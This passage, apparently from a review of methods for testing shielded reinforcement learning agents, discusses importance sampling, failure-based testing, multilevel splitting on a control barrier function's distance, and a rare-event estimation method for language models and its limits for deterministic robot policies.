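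Methods that reuse a shielded agent's training data have the same gaps in experience as the agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) estimates how an agent would perform under manipulated inputs by reweighting trajectories from its training, but reweighting can't add a crash that the trajectories don't contain. *Learning from the Test* (2026) compares an agent with a challenger trained by offline reinforcement learning. If the challenger learned only from a shielded agent's data, it would have the same gaps.

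Testers can use knowledge of the task to partly make up for the missing failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, which gives a search for low rewards little guidance. Its method instead uses human knowledge of the task to test the conditions most likely to be hard.

The distance in a shield's control barrier function could also help test the policy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes how classical methods approach a rare event through intermediate levels of a score, and this distance can serve as the score. A program could run 1,000 episodes, find the distance that only the closest 10% went below, and start the next 1,000 runs from the points where they crossed it. If the program repeats this and the distance reaches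 zero after six rounds, the estimated collision probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, after 6,000 runs instead of 3 million. This requires a simulator that can restore any state.

Their own method, designed for language models, also needs no recorded failures. It alters a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the compute used to alter the copy. It could in principle work for a robot policy that chooses its actions at random. But many robots run policies that always take the same action in a given state, and their failures depend on starting positions, gusts and other outside conditions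 that altering the policy does not make more frequent.
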